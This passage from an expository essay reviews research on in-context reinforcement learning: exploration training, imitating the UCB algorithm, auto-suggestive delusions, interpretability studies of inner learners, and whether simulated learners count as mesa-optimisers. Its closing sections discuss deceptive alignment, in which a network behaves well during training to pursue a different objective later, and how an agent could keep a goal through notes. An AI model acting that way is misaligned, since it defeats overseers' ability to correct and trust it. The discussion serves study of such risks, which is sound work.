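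Another approach is to train the model on the rewards it earns instead of on an algorithm's choices. When Schmied and colleagues did this with the smallest Gemma, the share of buttons it tried rose by 12 percentage points. A bonus during training for each untried button it chose raised the share more, from 50% to 70%.

Ordinary reinforcement learning gives a model little reason to explore if each attempt is rewarded only for its own result. To encourage exploration, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (*Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, 2025) gave a small model, Qwen3-4B, up to three attempts at the same puzzle, and added part of the reward from later attempts to each attempt's training reward. A success on the next attempt counted 60% as much as an immediate one, and a success two attempts later counted 36% as much. After a failure, the model wrote a note on what had gone wrong, which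 stayed in its context along with the record of the attempt. The model's weights stayed fixed during the tests.

The table shows the percentage of puzzles solved on the first attempt and within three attempts. Sokoban is a box-pushing puzzle, and Webshop simulates online shopping.

| Task | No extra training | Best ordinary reinforcement learning | Training across attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 6.8 → 12.9 | 41.6 → 44.1 | 42.4 → 55.9 |
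| MineSweeper | 4.5 → 8.6 | 52.0 → 55.1 | 44.1 → 74.4 |
| Webshop | 1.4 → 2.3 | 73.4 → 75.2 | 67.8 → 89.1 |

In MineSweeper and Webshop, training across attempts made the first attempt worse and the later ones much better, as one would expect if the model had learned to use its first attempt to gather information. This training also helped with new types of task, though these were set in the same simulated world as the training tasks. Jiang and colleagues trained models on four kinds of household chore in a text-based simulation and tested them on two others. On chores that involved cooling an object, the success rate was 81.0%, compared with 58.1% after ordinary reinforcement learning. On chores that involved two objects, it was 50.2%, compared with 36.0%.

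Exploration is still a weakness of language models, and researchers are trying to correct it through training. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) tests exploration in models up to Claude Opus 4.5 on household, science and crafting tasks, and reports that training agents to explore also improves their performance on the tasks.

### Copying a particular learner

Schmied and colleagues tested imitation directly by telling the largest Gemma model to write out the UCB algorithm, calculate each button's score and act on the scores. The model identified the right button in 87% of its calculations. But even when its calculation was correct, it picked the top-scoring button only 21% of the time. In 58% of these cases, it picked the best of the buttons it had already tried. Under the researchers' definitions, those two choices differ only when the model has never pressed the top-scoring button. So most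 often, the model correctly calculated that it should try a new button but chose one it had already tried.

Language models imitated UCB far better after fine-tuning than when given instructions. After training on 32,000 UCB runs, the smallest Gemma model had about the same regret as UCB, which meets the standard of a similar learning curve. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) reports that language models trained to imitate UCB outperformed it by exploring less. Models trained this way, or by reinforcement learning, were also more likely than the original models to stop exploring too early and fail badly. A higher average reward can therefore be a sign that a model is imitating the algorithm inaccurately, as it was in DeepMind's experiments.

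Comparing choices one by one is stricter, but the result depends on which histories the copy is given. When Krishnamurthy and colleagues ran UCB on 30-round histories, it picked the least-tried button 46% of the time if the histories came from random play, but only 9% if they came from UCB itself. A copy could match UCB closely on UCB's own histories and still go wrong after a mistake that UCB would never have made.

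The 2022 argument needed only a low-fidelity copy of a learning algorithm. Language models fine-tuned on UCB's choices meet that standard on bandit problems, but models that are only prompted often don't.

Simulations of human learners are harder to check, because nobody knows the exact algorithm a person follows. Suppose a pupil always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger, so that 52 − 17 comes out as 45. A faithful simulation would make the same mistake on 74 − 38 and answer 44. After a correction, it would improve at the pupil's pace. A language model that can already subtract has to avoid giving the right answer each time, and it may drop the mistake too quickly because it has nothing new to learn from the correction. Matching the pupil's average score would be weak evidence of a good simulation. A better test would compare the types of mistake, their order and the number of exercises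 before each one disappears.

Fine-tuning a language model on records of human behaviour can bring its choices closer to people's. The best-known example is Centaur, which Binz and others fine-tuned on people's choices in psychology experiments. Guiomar and colleagues cite this work but caution that similar choices may not show that a model uses the same computations or strategies as people.

Their own method describes each player by a few fitted numbers. One of these shows whether the player gives more weight to recent results (forgetful) or to early ones (stubborn). Longer reasoning moved the models closer to people on such measures. But the models were playing to win, and nobody had asked them to imitate a person. One could test a simulation of a particular person by fitting the same numbers to the person and the simulation and comparing the results.

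Predicting a person's next choice is also easier than simulating the person from start to finish, because the context contains the person's actual earlier choices instead of the model's own.

### When the model's own actions enter the record

A perfect predictor of an agent can still be a poor substitute for it. The model trained on experts at the two-armed machine, for example, treated its own random first pull as evidence of what an expert knew. Ortega and others (2021) formalized this mistake and called it an auto-suggestive delusion. In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024), Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues explain how it could affect language models. A model that is unsure who wrote a research paper might guess "Maxwell" when asked. Writers in the training text who named an author usually knew who it was, so once the name is in the context, the model continues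 as if Maxwell were the author.

Douglas and colleagues produced such delusions with a simulated padlock that has 15 switches. The correct settings of the first ten switches were the same in every game, while those of the last five were random. A small transformer was trained on games played by experts who knew the whole code. It could learn the first ten settings but had to guess the rest, and after guessing it was far too confident that the lock would open. The researchers then trained it further on its own games, including the failures, which mainly corrected its predictions about its own guesses. Their measure of delusion fell from 1.39 to 0.18, while the model's success rate rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%.

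They also describe a second problem, which arises even when the record hides nothing about the game. A player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, any sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time, and any other sequence loses. The training data come from players who choose at random, so they win only a quarter of the games they start with a diamond but half of those they start with a heart. A model asked to produce a winning game therefore starts with a heart two times in three, even though three diamonds would guarantee a win.

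Not starting with a diamond is a mistake for the model. When it does start with one, it goes on to choose two more, because every winning game in its data that starts with a diamond continues that way. It would therefore win every game if it always started with a diamond. It wins only two thirds of its games because its first choice reflects what random players would do next rather than what it would do itself.

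Further training on the model's own winning games solves this problem. Each round of training doubles the odds of starting with a diamond, from 1 to 2, to 1 to 1, to 2 to 1 and so on. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeating this process leads to an optimal policy in games with finitely many states, actions and steps, provided the model initially gives every action a nonzero probability. They point out that developers use related methods to turn language models into assistants.

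This remedy makes the model play better but imitate the random players less accurately, because it now always starts with a diamond and they do so half the time. Training a model to avoid mistakes may likewise make it harder for the model to simulate a pupil, since it would have to keep making the pupil's mistakes.

### Is in-context reinforcement learning a "rounding error"?

In the LessWrong discussion of DeepMind's paper, one commenter predicted that the capabilities models gained from in-context reinforcement learning would be a "rounding error" compared with those from ordinary training. The commenter argued that a few episodes are enough to learn a dark room, but that a learner can't estimate how a large environment with random events works if its observations keep dropping out of the context. The commenter still held this view about two years later, when context windows were much longer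 and OpenAI's o1 had shown the value of long reasoning before an answer.

Notes can overcome part of the memory problem. Jiang and colleagues trained one version of their model to keep only its written reflections and discard the records of earlier attempts. It solved 56.4% of Sokoban puzzles and 80.5% of MineSweeper puzzles, compared with 55.9% and 74.4% for the version that kept both. But the puzzles were short, and a large, noisy environment is much harder to summarize well.

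Success in unfamiliar games might seem to refute the prediction. The games in the ARC Prize Foundation's ARC-AGI-3, for example, come without instructions, so players have to discover the rules and the goal by playing.

However, a score on such games reflects much besides in-context learning. A new model that beats an older one also has different weights, so the gain may come largely from training. Training may have improved in-context learning, but it may also have improved planning, interpretation of the screen or general knowledge about games, such as the expectation that a key will open a door. The score also depends on the software around the model, which determines which earlier moves and results stay in the context.

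One could isolate in-context learning by having the same model play the same game with and without the record of its earlier attempts. Jiang and colleagues report results that come fairly close to this comparison. On MineSweeper, training across attempts raised first-attempt success by 39.6 percentage points, and the next two attempts added another 30.3. On Sokoban, the figures were 35.6 and 13.5. The later gains are substantial, although some of them may come simply from having more tries. Models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning gained only about three points from extra attempts on either puzzle, but their attempts were also less varied, so each retry was less likely to succeed by luck.

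Treating training and in-context learning as separate sources of ability is also misleading. Without extra training, the same model gained only 4.1 points from two more attempts at MineSweeper. Training across attempts taught it to use the extra attempts better, so the additional improvement depended on both training and in-context learning.

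## What has been found inside models that learn in context?

Researchers have to examine how a network computes its outputs to find out whether a simulated learner follows the original's update rule or only makes the same choices. They have done this mainly with small transformers trained on regression, sequence prediction and navigation, and occasionally with large language models. In several cases they found parts of familiar algorithms, and in one they found a method that fits neither of the usual descriptions of reinforcement learning.

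### Comparing, decoding and blocking

The simplest method gives the model and a known algorithm the same inputs and measures how much their outputs differ. This can tell candidate algorithms apart only on inputs where their outputs differ. In the earlier regression problem with the examples (1, 2) and (2, 3), each gradient step halved the distance to the best weight, 1.6. A direct formula computes that weight in one step by dividing Σxy = 8 by Σx² = 5. After ten gradient steps, the weights from the two procedures differ by less than 0.002. Comparing outputs could easily distinguish one gradient step from the formula, but ten steps would be hard to distinguish from it.

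In decoding, or probing, researchers run the network on many problems, record the activations at some layer, and train a second, much simpler model to predict a chosen quantity from them. If this probe succeeds on new problems, the activations contain information about the quantity, but the network may not use that information and may never have computed the quantity. For example, a probe can estimate the distance between an agent and its goal from activations that hold their coordinates, even if the network never calculates a distance. Researchers therefore prefer probes that can do little computation, such as a weighted sum, and repeat the test on networks that have no need for the quantity.

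Researchers have to interfere with a network to learn whether it uses some information. They can block attention from one position to chosen others, so that a layer cannot read what is stored there, or set some of the activations to zero. If the output gets worse, the missing information probably mattered. But the output may also get worse because the change pushed the network into a state that never occurs in normal operation, so a comparable change elsewhere is a useful control. If the output stays the same, the network may have had a second copy of the information.

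### Which regression method a trained model matches

Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?*, used the first two methods on transformers trained to solve linear regression problems. Their main comparison used a 16-layer network and problems with eight input features. When the data contained no noise, the network's predictions nearly matched those of ordinary least squares, which picks the weights with the smallest squared error. The predictions from single gradient steps, one pass of gradient descent through the examples, and averages of the most similar examples were all much further from the network's.

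The agreement held even with fewer than eight examples, when many sets of weights fit the data perfectly. With two features, a single example with input (1, 1) and output 2 fits the weights (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1), among others. Least squares conventionally takes the smallest set, (1, 1), and predicts 1 for the new input (1, 0). A rule that copies the output of the nearest example predicts 2. Agreement with so few examples is good evidence because reasonable methods give different answers.

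Akyürek and colleagues then added noise. The best possible predictor is then ridge regression, which pulls the estimated weights towards zero with strength λ. The ideal λ is the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the true weights. In the two-point example, the estimate is 8/(5 + λ), so it falls from 1.6 to 1.33 as λ rises from 0 to 1. When the researchers varied the noise and the spread of the true weights, the λ that best described the network's predictions was always the ideal one.

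On noiseless problems, a one-layer network came closest to a single gradient step, although the match was poor. Networks with two to four layers came closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more to least squares. So the same training objective led to different learners depending on how much computation the network could do. For ridge-like predictions on problems with 16 features, the networks needed only 32 activations at each position, whereas the researchers' own construction needed a number that grows with the square of the number of features.

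Akyürek and colleagues probed the network for the final weights and for the sum of each input times its output (8 in the two-point example), two quantities that a regression algorithm would be likely to compute. On problems with four features, these became readable in the expected order, the sum around layer 7 and the weights around layer 12. The probes needed a hidden layer of their own to do this well, so the network did not store the quantities in the simple form that the proofs use. Probes recovered the sums less accurately from a network trained on problems that all had the same weights, so that it had nothing to learn from the context.

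These results still don't show which algorithm the network uses. Gradient descent from zero multiplies the 8 by a step size, and the direct formula divides it by 5, so both would leave an 8 in the activations. The probes also don't show whether the network's predictions depend on the recovered numbers.

### An inner learner from next-item prediction

In that experiment, every training sequence was a regression problem with labelled answers. Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, asked whether ordinary next-item prediction could produce a similar mechanism. They trained on sequences from simulated systems. In the simplest kind, each state was a list of numbers, and multiplying it by a hidden matrix, fixed within a sequence, gave the next state. If each state is a single number, the matrix is just a multiplier, so 1, 2, 4 continues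 with 8, and 8, 4, 2 continues with 1. To predict well, a model has to infer the multiplier from the context.

The researchers proposed that the first layer turns the sequence into examples, here 1→2 and 2→4, and that later layers fit a linear model to them by reducing

L_t(Φ) = Σ_{t′<t} ½ ‖s_{t′+1} − Φ s_{t′}‖².

Here s_t is the state at step t, and Φ is the network's current estimate of the hidden matrix. This is the same regression error as before, with the next state as the correct answer. They called the fitting process a mesa-optimiser, though whether the term fits is a separate question.

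Probes supported the first part of the proposal. After training, the first layer's output at each position contained the current and previous states but almost nothing about earlier ones. When the researchers hid part of each state, one observation was no longer enough to predict the next, and the first layer retained several past observations, as the theory had predicted.

For the second part, the researchers began with linear attention and gave the network ready-made pairs. A single trained layer closely reproduced one gradient step. A six-layer network performed almost exactly as well as a six-layer version of the algorithm in their theory. That algorithm mostly rescales the inputs so that a gradient step then comes close to the best fit. The researchers had tuned it to predict well, not to resemble the network, so the tuning does not explain the agreement.

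They then studied standard transformers with softmax attention. The next state became easier to decode with each layer, as expected if the network were gradually improving an estimate. When states had enough dimensions, the researchers could replace any attention layer after the first with a linear imitation and lose almost no performance. Replacing the first layer hurt performance much more, because that layer pairs the states, which requires nearly exact copying.

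The linear layers are evidence against a rival explanation, the induction head. According to *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), when an item recurs, the head attends to the position after the earlier occurrence and copies what is there. For numerical states, it averages what followed the most similar past states. After 1, 2, 4, it would predict 4, because the closest past state to 4 is 2, which was followed by 4, while the fitted model predicts 8. Retrieval of this kind needs strongly nonlinear attention, and its errors grow quickly with the number of dimensions.

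A characteristic mistake provides further evidence. The researchers gave their trained networks regression problems as a plain list of inputs and outputs. For example, in the list 3, 6, 1, 2, 5, the real examples are 3→6 and 1→2, and the new input is 5. The rule is to double the input, so the answer is 10. A learner that pairs every item with its successor also fits 6→1 and 2→5, which makes its best multiplier 36/50 = 0.72 and its prediction 3.6. As the trained networks saw more examples, their error rose at first and then fell, but they remained worse than proper regression. A least-squares program that made the same false pairings had a similar error curve. A general measure of skill would have shown only that the networks were mediocre learners, without revealing this similarity.

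The researchers also designed an attention layer that solves the least-squares problem exactly. A two-layer network containing this layer outperformed all the standard transformers, which they count as evidence for their theory. This is weaker evidence than the mistake, because any good predictor would approach the least-squares solution on these tasks, whatever method it used.

### The challenge from pretrained language models

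Both studies used small models and artificial data, most of which was best predicted by fitting a linear rule. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, object that such results show what transformers can do after specialised training, not what language models do after training on ordinary text. They tested whether LLaMA-7B learns in context by gradient descent, mainly using short classification tasks such as sorting news stories by topic.

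One of their arguments is that in-context learning is more sensitive to the order of examples than gradient descent is. Gradient descent on a batch adds up the examples' contributions, so their order makes no difference. When the researchers shuffled eight examples in the prompt, LLaMA's predictions changed considerably, and they changed more than the predictions of copies fine-tuned with variants of gradient descent that can be sensitive to order.

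Shen and colleagues also fine-tuned LLaMA on the same examples they put in the prompt, then compared the ten next words that the prompted and fine-tuned models rated most probable. These lists overlapped less than those of two prompted models that saw the examples in different orders. Fine-tuning also needed more data. On the news task, its accuracy was 42% with eight examples and 69% with 512. They suggest that a prompted model may recognise the task and draw on what it has already learned, much like the models that recognised familiar coins or Markov chains.

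These comparisons are strong evidence against the idea that examples in a prompt act like fine-tuning the whole network. They provide less evidence about an inner learner of the kind that von Oswald and colleagues described, which fits a small model held in the activations without changing LLaMA's weights. Shen and colleagues tried fine-tuning one matrix in a single layer as a substitute and again found a gap, but they acknowledge that they could not test every possible part of the network. Sensitivity to order does not rule out an inner learner either, because LLaMA processes text from left to right. Its representation of each example depends on the ones before it, so a gradient step on those representations would also depend on the order.

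Shen and colleagues' last objection is that the constructed weights are implausible. At LLaMA's size, more than 99.99% of the entries in some matrices would have to be zero, and the real matrices have far fewer entries near zero. This is a fair objection to the literal construction, but rotating the coordinates of the activations would fill in the zeros without changing what linear attention computes, so dense matrices don't rule out the same algorithm in another form. Shen and colleagues conclude that the equivalence remains an open hypothesis.

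### Prediction errors in Llama

Reinforcement learning offers a different quantity to look for. Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, looked for the temporal-difference error inside Llama 3 70B, a language model with 80 layers. Their reference algorithm was Q-learning, which estimates the value Q of each action in each state. Its error has the familiar form, with the best next action supplying the value of the next state:

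δ = r + γ max_a Q(s′, a) − Q(s, a).

In the first task, Llama chose left or right to enter one of two states, then chose again and received a reward. The first choice never produced a reward directly. If the best action in the new state is worth 10, γ is 0.9 and the earlier estimate was 0, the error on arrival is 9 even though the reward is 0. A learner that counts only immediate rewards would compute an error of 0 and never learn which first choice was better.

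Llama often learned the best choices within 30 episodes, the first seven of which the researchers played at random. An 8-billion-parameter version stayed near chance. Q-learning predicted the larger model's choices somewhat better than the short-sighted learner did, and much better than a rule that repeats frequent actions.

The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on Llama's activations. These networks rewrite each activation vector, which has 8,192 numbers, as a combination of a few active features, which are often easier to interpret than single activations. One feature in layer 34 had a correlation of 0.58 with the temporal-difference error. When the researchers set it to zero before each choice, Llama performed worse and its behaviour became less like Q-learning. Llama's behaviour did not become less like Q-learning when they set the feature least correlated with the error to zero.

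Their second task comes close to simulated learning. Llama read the records of Q-learning agents learning to cross a 5×5 grid and predicted each agent's next action. Its predictions improved as the record grew, and they were better with the true rewards than with random ones, so it was not merely continuing a familiar sequence of moves. Features in four layers had correlations of at least 0.75 with the error. Switching them off made the predictions markedly worse, while switching off control features made little difference. However, the context always contained the real agent's actions, so Llama's predictions never affected the states and rewards that followed.

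A feature might follow these errors because it responds to anything unexpected. The third task helps rule this out. Llama read a random walk around a network of 15 named points, with no rewards, and predicted the next point. Temporal-difference learning can also estimate which points tend to come up later in a walk. The best-matching features had a correlation of 0.60 with that method's errors, compared with 0.18 for a simple measure of surprise. Switching off the best one lowered Llama's accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9%.

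Experiments by Demircan and colleagues support the claim that Llama contains signals resembling temporal-difference errors, and that its performance on these tasks depends on them. This is narrower than their conclusion that language models implement temporal-difference learning. A correlation of 0.58 accounts for only about a third of the variation, and the researchers picked the best match from a large set of features. The control features may have had little influence on anything, so switching off equally active but unrelated features would have been a stricter test. The researchers acknowledge that they do not know how the network computes the signals, and that their autoencoders were specific to each task.

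### A navigator with neither standard values nor a plan

A smaller model can be examined more thoroughly. Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, trained three-layer transformers to navigate and then tried to reconstruct the whole method the models used. Like Lee and colleagues, they trained the models to predict optimal actions rather than the actions in learning histories. The model had to choose the best action from a given position, using a record of mostly random exploration in its context. It therefore had no learner to imitate and did not have to explore for itself.

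One set of tasks used a 5×5 grid with a hidden reward. The model received each square as a list of ten random numbers rather than as coordinates. Neighbouring squares had similar lists, and the lists were different in every task. The other set used mazes shaped like branching trees, with the reward at the end of a branch. The test maze had seven levels and 127 positions, and at each position the model could go back towards the root, take the left or right branch, or stay.

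In new grids, the model performed close to its best once the record contained a single reward. It did better than Q-learning programs trained on the same record until their estimates settled. In two tests where the record contained only a roundabout route, it took the shortest route over 60% of the time, compared with 2% for chance.

Fang and Rajan first looked for the values that a standard reinforcement learner would store. In the grid, a probe could recover these values accurately, but it recovered a variant based on straight-line distance even more accurately. Opposite corners are eight moves apart, since the model can't move diagonally, but 5.7 squares apart in a straight line. A value estimate should depend on the number of moves, so the probe was probably picking up a map of the grid. In the maze, the recovered values were reliable only within two or three steps of the reward, too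 few to guide a route of up to twelve steps.

The researchers next looked for path planning, which requires consulting the positions between the start and the reward. They measured how much each remembered step influenced the decision, and blocked attention from the decision to the steps involving a particular position. Steps near the current position and near the reward mattered, but the model didn't need the ones in between.

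In the grid, the model appears to use geometry instead. With a longer record, its representations of the squares formed a grid, even when the researchers removed every reward from the record. By the second layer, probes could recover the current position and the angle from there to the reward. Blocking access to steps near the current position or the reward hurt performance when done in the second layer, but not in the other two. Fang and Rajan infer that the second layer compares the two positions and that the model then moves in the resulting direction. If the reward is three squares to the right and one up, the angle is about 18 degrees, so the model goes right.

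This resembles the return-to-the-reward rule that the LessWrong post proposed for Dark Room, but is more sophisticated. The model does learn something substantial in context, because it works out how a set of arbitrary codes is laid out as a space. But once it has learned that layout, it needs only the direction of the reward.

The maze required a different method, because straight-line directions don't help in a tree. From almost every position, the best move is back towards the root. The exceptions are the reward and the six positions on the path from the root to the reward, where the model has to take the correct branch. Always moving back would be correct in about 95% of positions, but the model would get stuck at the root.

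The trained model did go back by default. To find out how it handled the exceptions, the researchers restricted what the final layer could read. The model still chose correctly when that layer could read only remembered steps that involved the current position. Probes showed that, besides the original experience, the representations of those steps encoded whether the step lay on the path to the reward and which action would reverse it. For instance, if the model had once moved back from a left branch, the memory of that step also encoded that going left would lead into the branch again. The model's choices got worse when the final layer could read only steps off the path.

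These tags became readable in earlier layers for positions near the reward and the root, and only in later layers for the positions in between. Fang and Rajan suggest that the model links remembered steps backwards from the reward, tagging each step on the path, and then just looks up the tag when it has to act.

They place both methods outside the standard division between learning values and planning with a model of the environment. That fairly describes what happens at the moment of decision. In the maze, though, the earlier layers join up the steps along a route. They work backwards from a reward, as temporal-difference learning does when it spreads value, but pass on a tag instead of a number. Whether this counts as planning in advance depends on how broadly one defines planning.

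The account also has gaps. For each set of tasks, Fang and Rajan analysed the best of their trained networks, although a six-layer network and one trained on unrelated codes gave similar results in several of the maze tests. The evidence for the grid explanation comes from decoding the angle and finding where the model needs information. A more direct test would be to change the angle inside the network and see whether the model turned accordingly.

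### What behaviour leaves undecided

Fang and Rajan note that earlier researchers studied the behaviour of agents trained in a similar way and concluded that the agents planned. Fang and Rajan's own model took shortcuts that would have suggested the same. In an open grid, a planner and a model that follows the angle to the reward both take a shortest route, so successful journeys cannot distinguish them. A wall across the direct line might distinguish them, but a model that had never encountered a wall could fail for reasons other than an inability to plan.

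Fitting algorithms to behaviour has a similar limit, since it can only rank the candidates that researchers think of. Q-learning described Llama's choices better than two alternatives did, but a fourth method could do better still. *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* (2026) concerns whether trained transformers choose among arms as a Thompson sampler would. Even if they do, that would not establish what procedure they use. Theoretical work on ordinary networks is only beginning. *Beyond Linear Attention* (2026) presents what it calls the first theoretical analysis of how transformers with softmax attention estimate values in context.

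No published study appears to have examined the internals of a model trained by algorithm distillation. We can't assume that such a model uses the mechanisms found in Fang and Rajan's model, which was trained on optimal actions, or in Llama, which was trained on general text. DeepMind's Dark Room models, which were trained this way, might have stored the location of the last reward, kept running estimates of value, or identified which of the 81 tasks they faced.

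## Does a simulated learner count as internal optimisation?

People use the word "optimiser" in different senses, so knowing exactly how a model computes its choices would not settle whether it is one. Some people require a search through options, others require only steady progress towards a goal, and some researchers apply the word to any learning procedure inside a network. The two-armed machine is a convenient case for comparing these senses. As before, the context shows two wins and a loss on arm A and two losses on arm B, and the model gives A a probability of 31/35, as a Thompson sampler would.

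### Search, control and learning

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019), which introduced the term mesa-optimisation, gives the strictest definition of internal optimisation. Under this definition, a system is an optimiser if it searches internally through a space of possibilities, such as outputs, plans or policies, for those that score highly on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". The training procedure is the base optimiser, and its criterion is the base objective. If the network it produces is also an optimiser, the network is called a mesa-optimiser, and the criterion it uses to choose among possible outputs is its mesa-objective. Programmers specify the base objective but not the mesa-objective, which is whatever objective happened to work well in training.

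Under this definition, a system's internal structure, not its behaviour, makes it an optimiser. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle but does no searching itself, because its designer did the searching. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Evan Hubinger called the definition "very mechanistic" and mentioned rival accounts, including the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance. On Dennett's account, a system has goals if treating it as a rational agent predicts its behaviour well. The bandit model would pass that test fairly easily, since we can predict it well by supposing that it wants to win.

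Whether the model passes the stricter test depends on how it arrives at 31/35. If it looks up the five results in a stored table, it fails because it doesn't search. It probably also fails if it counts the wins and losses and applies a formula. A Thompson sampler's choice of the arm with the higher draw could count as a very small search, but the model doesn't need that step because it only has to output a probability.

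A model of a more far-sighted gambler could pass. Suppose two pulls remain and the gambler wants as many wins as possible. After the five results, A's expected payout rate is 0.6 and B's is 0.25. Pulling A first gives 0.6 expected wins. After a win A's rate rises to 2/3, and after a loss it falls to 1/2, which still beats B. The total for starting with A is therefore

0.6 + 0.6 × 2/3 + 0.4 × 1/2 = 1.2.

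Starting with B gives 0.25, and A is the better second pull whatever the result, so the total is 0.85. A network that computed both totals and chose the larger would be searching under an explicit objective. But following the rule "pull the arm with the better record" also leads to A here, so the choice alone would not show that the network had planned.

Hubinger and colleagues also count learning algorithms as optimisers, because they search through possible parameters for ones that score well. On the two-armed machine, learning requires no search, because a loss on A adds one to a count. In a linear bandit, where each arm has a list of features, a network might instead fit its estimates by gradient descent, as in the construction by Lin and colleagues. Gradient descent looks more like a search, but its objective here is the accuracy of the estimates. A network could therefore contain an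 optimiser in this sense without ranking any outcome in the world above another.

A post on LessWrong argues that search is only one kind of optimisation and that control is another. A controller, such as a thermostat or a guided missile, moves towards its target at every moment but cannot try out several actions and keep the best. The post calls trained networks that search mesa-searchers and those that control mesa-controllers. The bandit model is a controller whatever happens inside it, because its choices move towards the better arm. The rule "repeat the last action that was rewarded" would also qualify. According to the post, searchers are probably more dangerous than simple controllers, because a searcher could model its surroundings, including its own training, and plan accordingly.

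The post's author nevertheless worries about a third type, the mesa-learner, which carries out a learning algorithm in its activations. Such a network may not search, but it could adapt to new situations in ways that a collection of fixed reactions could not. The author would reserve the name for networks with a general learning procedure, but uses a weather example to show that the line is hard to draw. Suppose a predictor has learned that wet days come in runs. It will expect more rain after each wet day, which looks like learning from examples, although it is applying one fixed fact about the climate. The more the pattern of rain itself changes, the more the predictor has to adapt, and at some point it becomes hard to distinguish from a general learner. A bandit model that can only tell 80% arms from 20% arms would be close to the first predictor, and one that can estimate any payout rate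 would be closer to a general learner.

Machine-learning researchers often use the term more loosely. Von Oswald and colleagues, for example, used "mesa-optimiser" for the process by which their networks fitted a linear rule to the context. In this usage, any inner learning procedure qualifies, however narrow and whatever its purpose.

The table applies the three main usages to four ways in which a model might play a bandit.

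| What the model does inside | Internal search | Control | Inner learning procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the record in a stored table | No | Yes | No |
| Counts wins and losses and applies a formula | No | Yes | Yes |
| Fits its estimates by gradient descent | Arguably | Yes | Yes |
| Updates its estimates and compares future pulls | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An observer who saw only the choices could fill in the control column and nothing else.

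### The simulator view

Hubinger and colleagues use "mesa-optimiser" for the network as a whole and warn against thinking of it as a subagent inside the network. This usage fits a network trained to play one game for reward, where there is only one agent to describe, but it fits less well when the same network can imitate a gambler who wants to win and, given a different record, one who wants to lose.

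In "Simulators", janus deals with this by separating the model from the characters it produces, which the essay calls simulacra. It compares the model to the laws of physics, which determine what happens to people but don't share their goals. Similarly, a model trained to predict can simulate agents with any goal, and with any degree of skill up to the limit of its own ability. With the record above, it would favour A for the first gambler and B for the second. Neither goal describes the network, because it would produce either gambler equally readily.

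Janus also points out that a model trained only on existing text never acts on its predictions during training, so training does not favour predictions that would change the world or make later text easier to predict. One might expect an agent that cared about accurate prediction to make both kinds. Janus therefore rejects the idea that the model is an agent whose only desire is to play roles well.

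*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) illustrates the separation with an imaginary encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe one set of statements, a third believe another, and the rest believe both sets, including the contradictions. Andreas trained a small recurrent network on 10,000 articles of ten statements each, without author labels. Of the articles it then generated, 31% were consistent with the first kind of author, 33% with the second, and 36% only with an author who believed both sets. A simple probe of the network's state at the fifth item identified the type of author in 98% of new articles. When Andreas started the network in the average state for articles by the first kind of author, its output matched that author's beliefs 89% of the time.

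The network as a whole has no consistent set of beliefs, but it can be made to write like someone who does. Andreas argues that something similar holds for goals, though the evidence from real text is patchier. In one study Andreas describes, a network trained on 82 million product reviews developed a single unit that tracked whether the reviewer was praising or criticising. Setting that unit high or low controlled whether the network wrote praise or criticism.

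*Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* makes the related argument that predictive models rank outcomes by how likely they are, whereas an optimiser ranks them by how good they are. If the prompt calls for a large number of paperclips, the model will probably describe someone buying them from a shop, because that is how people usually get paperclips. Predicting this does not require a search for the plan that yields the most paperclips.

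Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, go further and deny that there is even one definite character. They use the game of 20 questions as an example. A person thinks of an object at the start and answers questions about it. A chatbot has usually chosen nothing, and each of its answers only has to fit the earlier ones. If the player gives up, asks for the object and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits all its answers. In the same way, they argue, a model keeps open many characters who could have produced the conversation so far. The characters may appear to have goals, but the model underneath has none, "not even simulated versions".

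### A goal without an owner

A computation that optimises does so no matter whose goal it serves, which is a problem for this view. Suppose a simulated gambler is connected to a real slot machine, and the network works out which sequence of pulls should win most. The network is then selecting actions by their expected winnings, and the money is real whether we attribute the goal to the model or to the gambler. The definition by Hubinger and colleagues doesn't depend on who owns the goal. The comparison with physics doesn't help this view either, since people optimise even though the laws of physics have no goals.

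Shanahan and colleagues partly concede this. Once a model can affect the world, through its users or tools such as email, they find the difference between playing an agent and being one "a little moot". Andreas is willing to say that, in contexts where a language model simulates beliefs and goals, it has them in the same sense as a program that plans a robot's movements.

Hubinger and colleagues suggested in 2019 that imitation might even encourage internal optimisation. Predicting what a person will do may require a process similar to human judgement, including motives for preferring one decision to another. A network with the machinery to model someone else's optimisation could probably reuse it for its own optimisation.

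A model may also solve problems without simulating a character who solves them. Suppose a text contains the line "221 = 13 × 17". The writer may have started with 13 and 17 and multiplied them, but a model that has read only as far as the equals sign has to find the factors. If it tries possible divisors, it performs a search that the writer may not have performed. A critic of janus's essay made this point with harder examples, and concluded that predicting text involves a good deal of ordinary problem-solving as well as simulation.

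Defenders of the simulator view can accept that the network is optimising and still say that the goal lasts only as long as the role. If the prompt describes a gambler who wants to lose instead of one who wants to win, the same search runs with the opposite objective, and the search stops when the scene ends. This matters for safety because the case that most concerns Hubinger and colleagues is deceptive alignment, in which a network behaves well during training so that it can pursue a different objective later. They say this requires an objective that extends beyond a single update to the network's weights, which a gambler simulated for only a hundred pulls doesn't have.

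That is a good reply for a short game played by a model trained only to predict, but it weakens as the role gets longer. Shanahan and colleagues note that a chatbot could commit to an object in 20 questions by recording it in a hidden monologue. It could record a goal the same way, and the goal would last as long as the notes. An agent that works for days and reads its notes each morning could keep a goal for a long time without any change to its weights.

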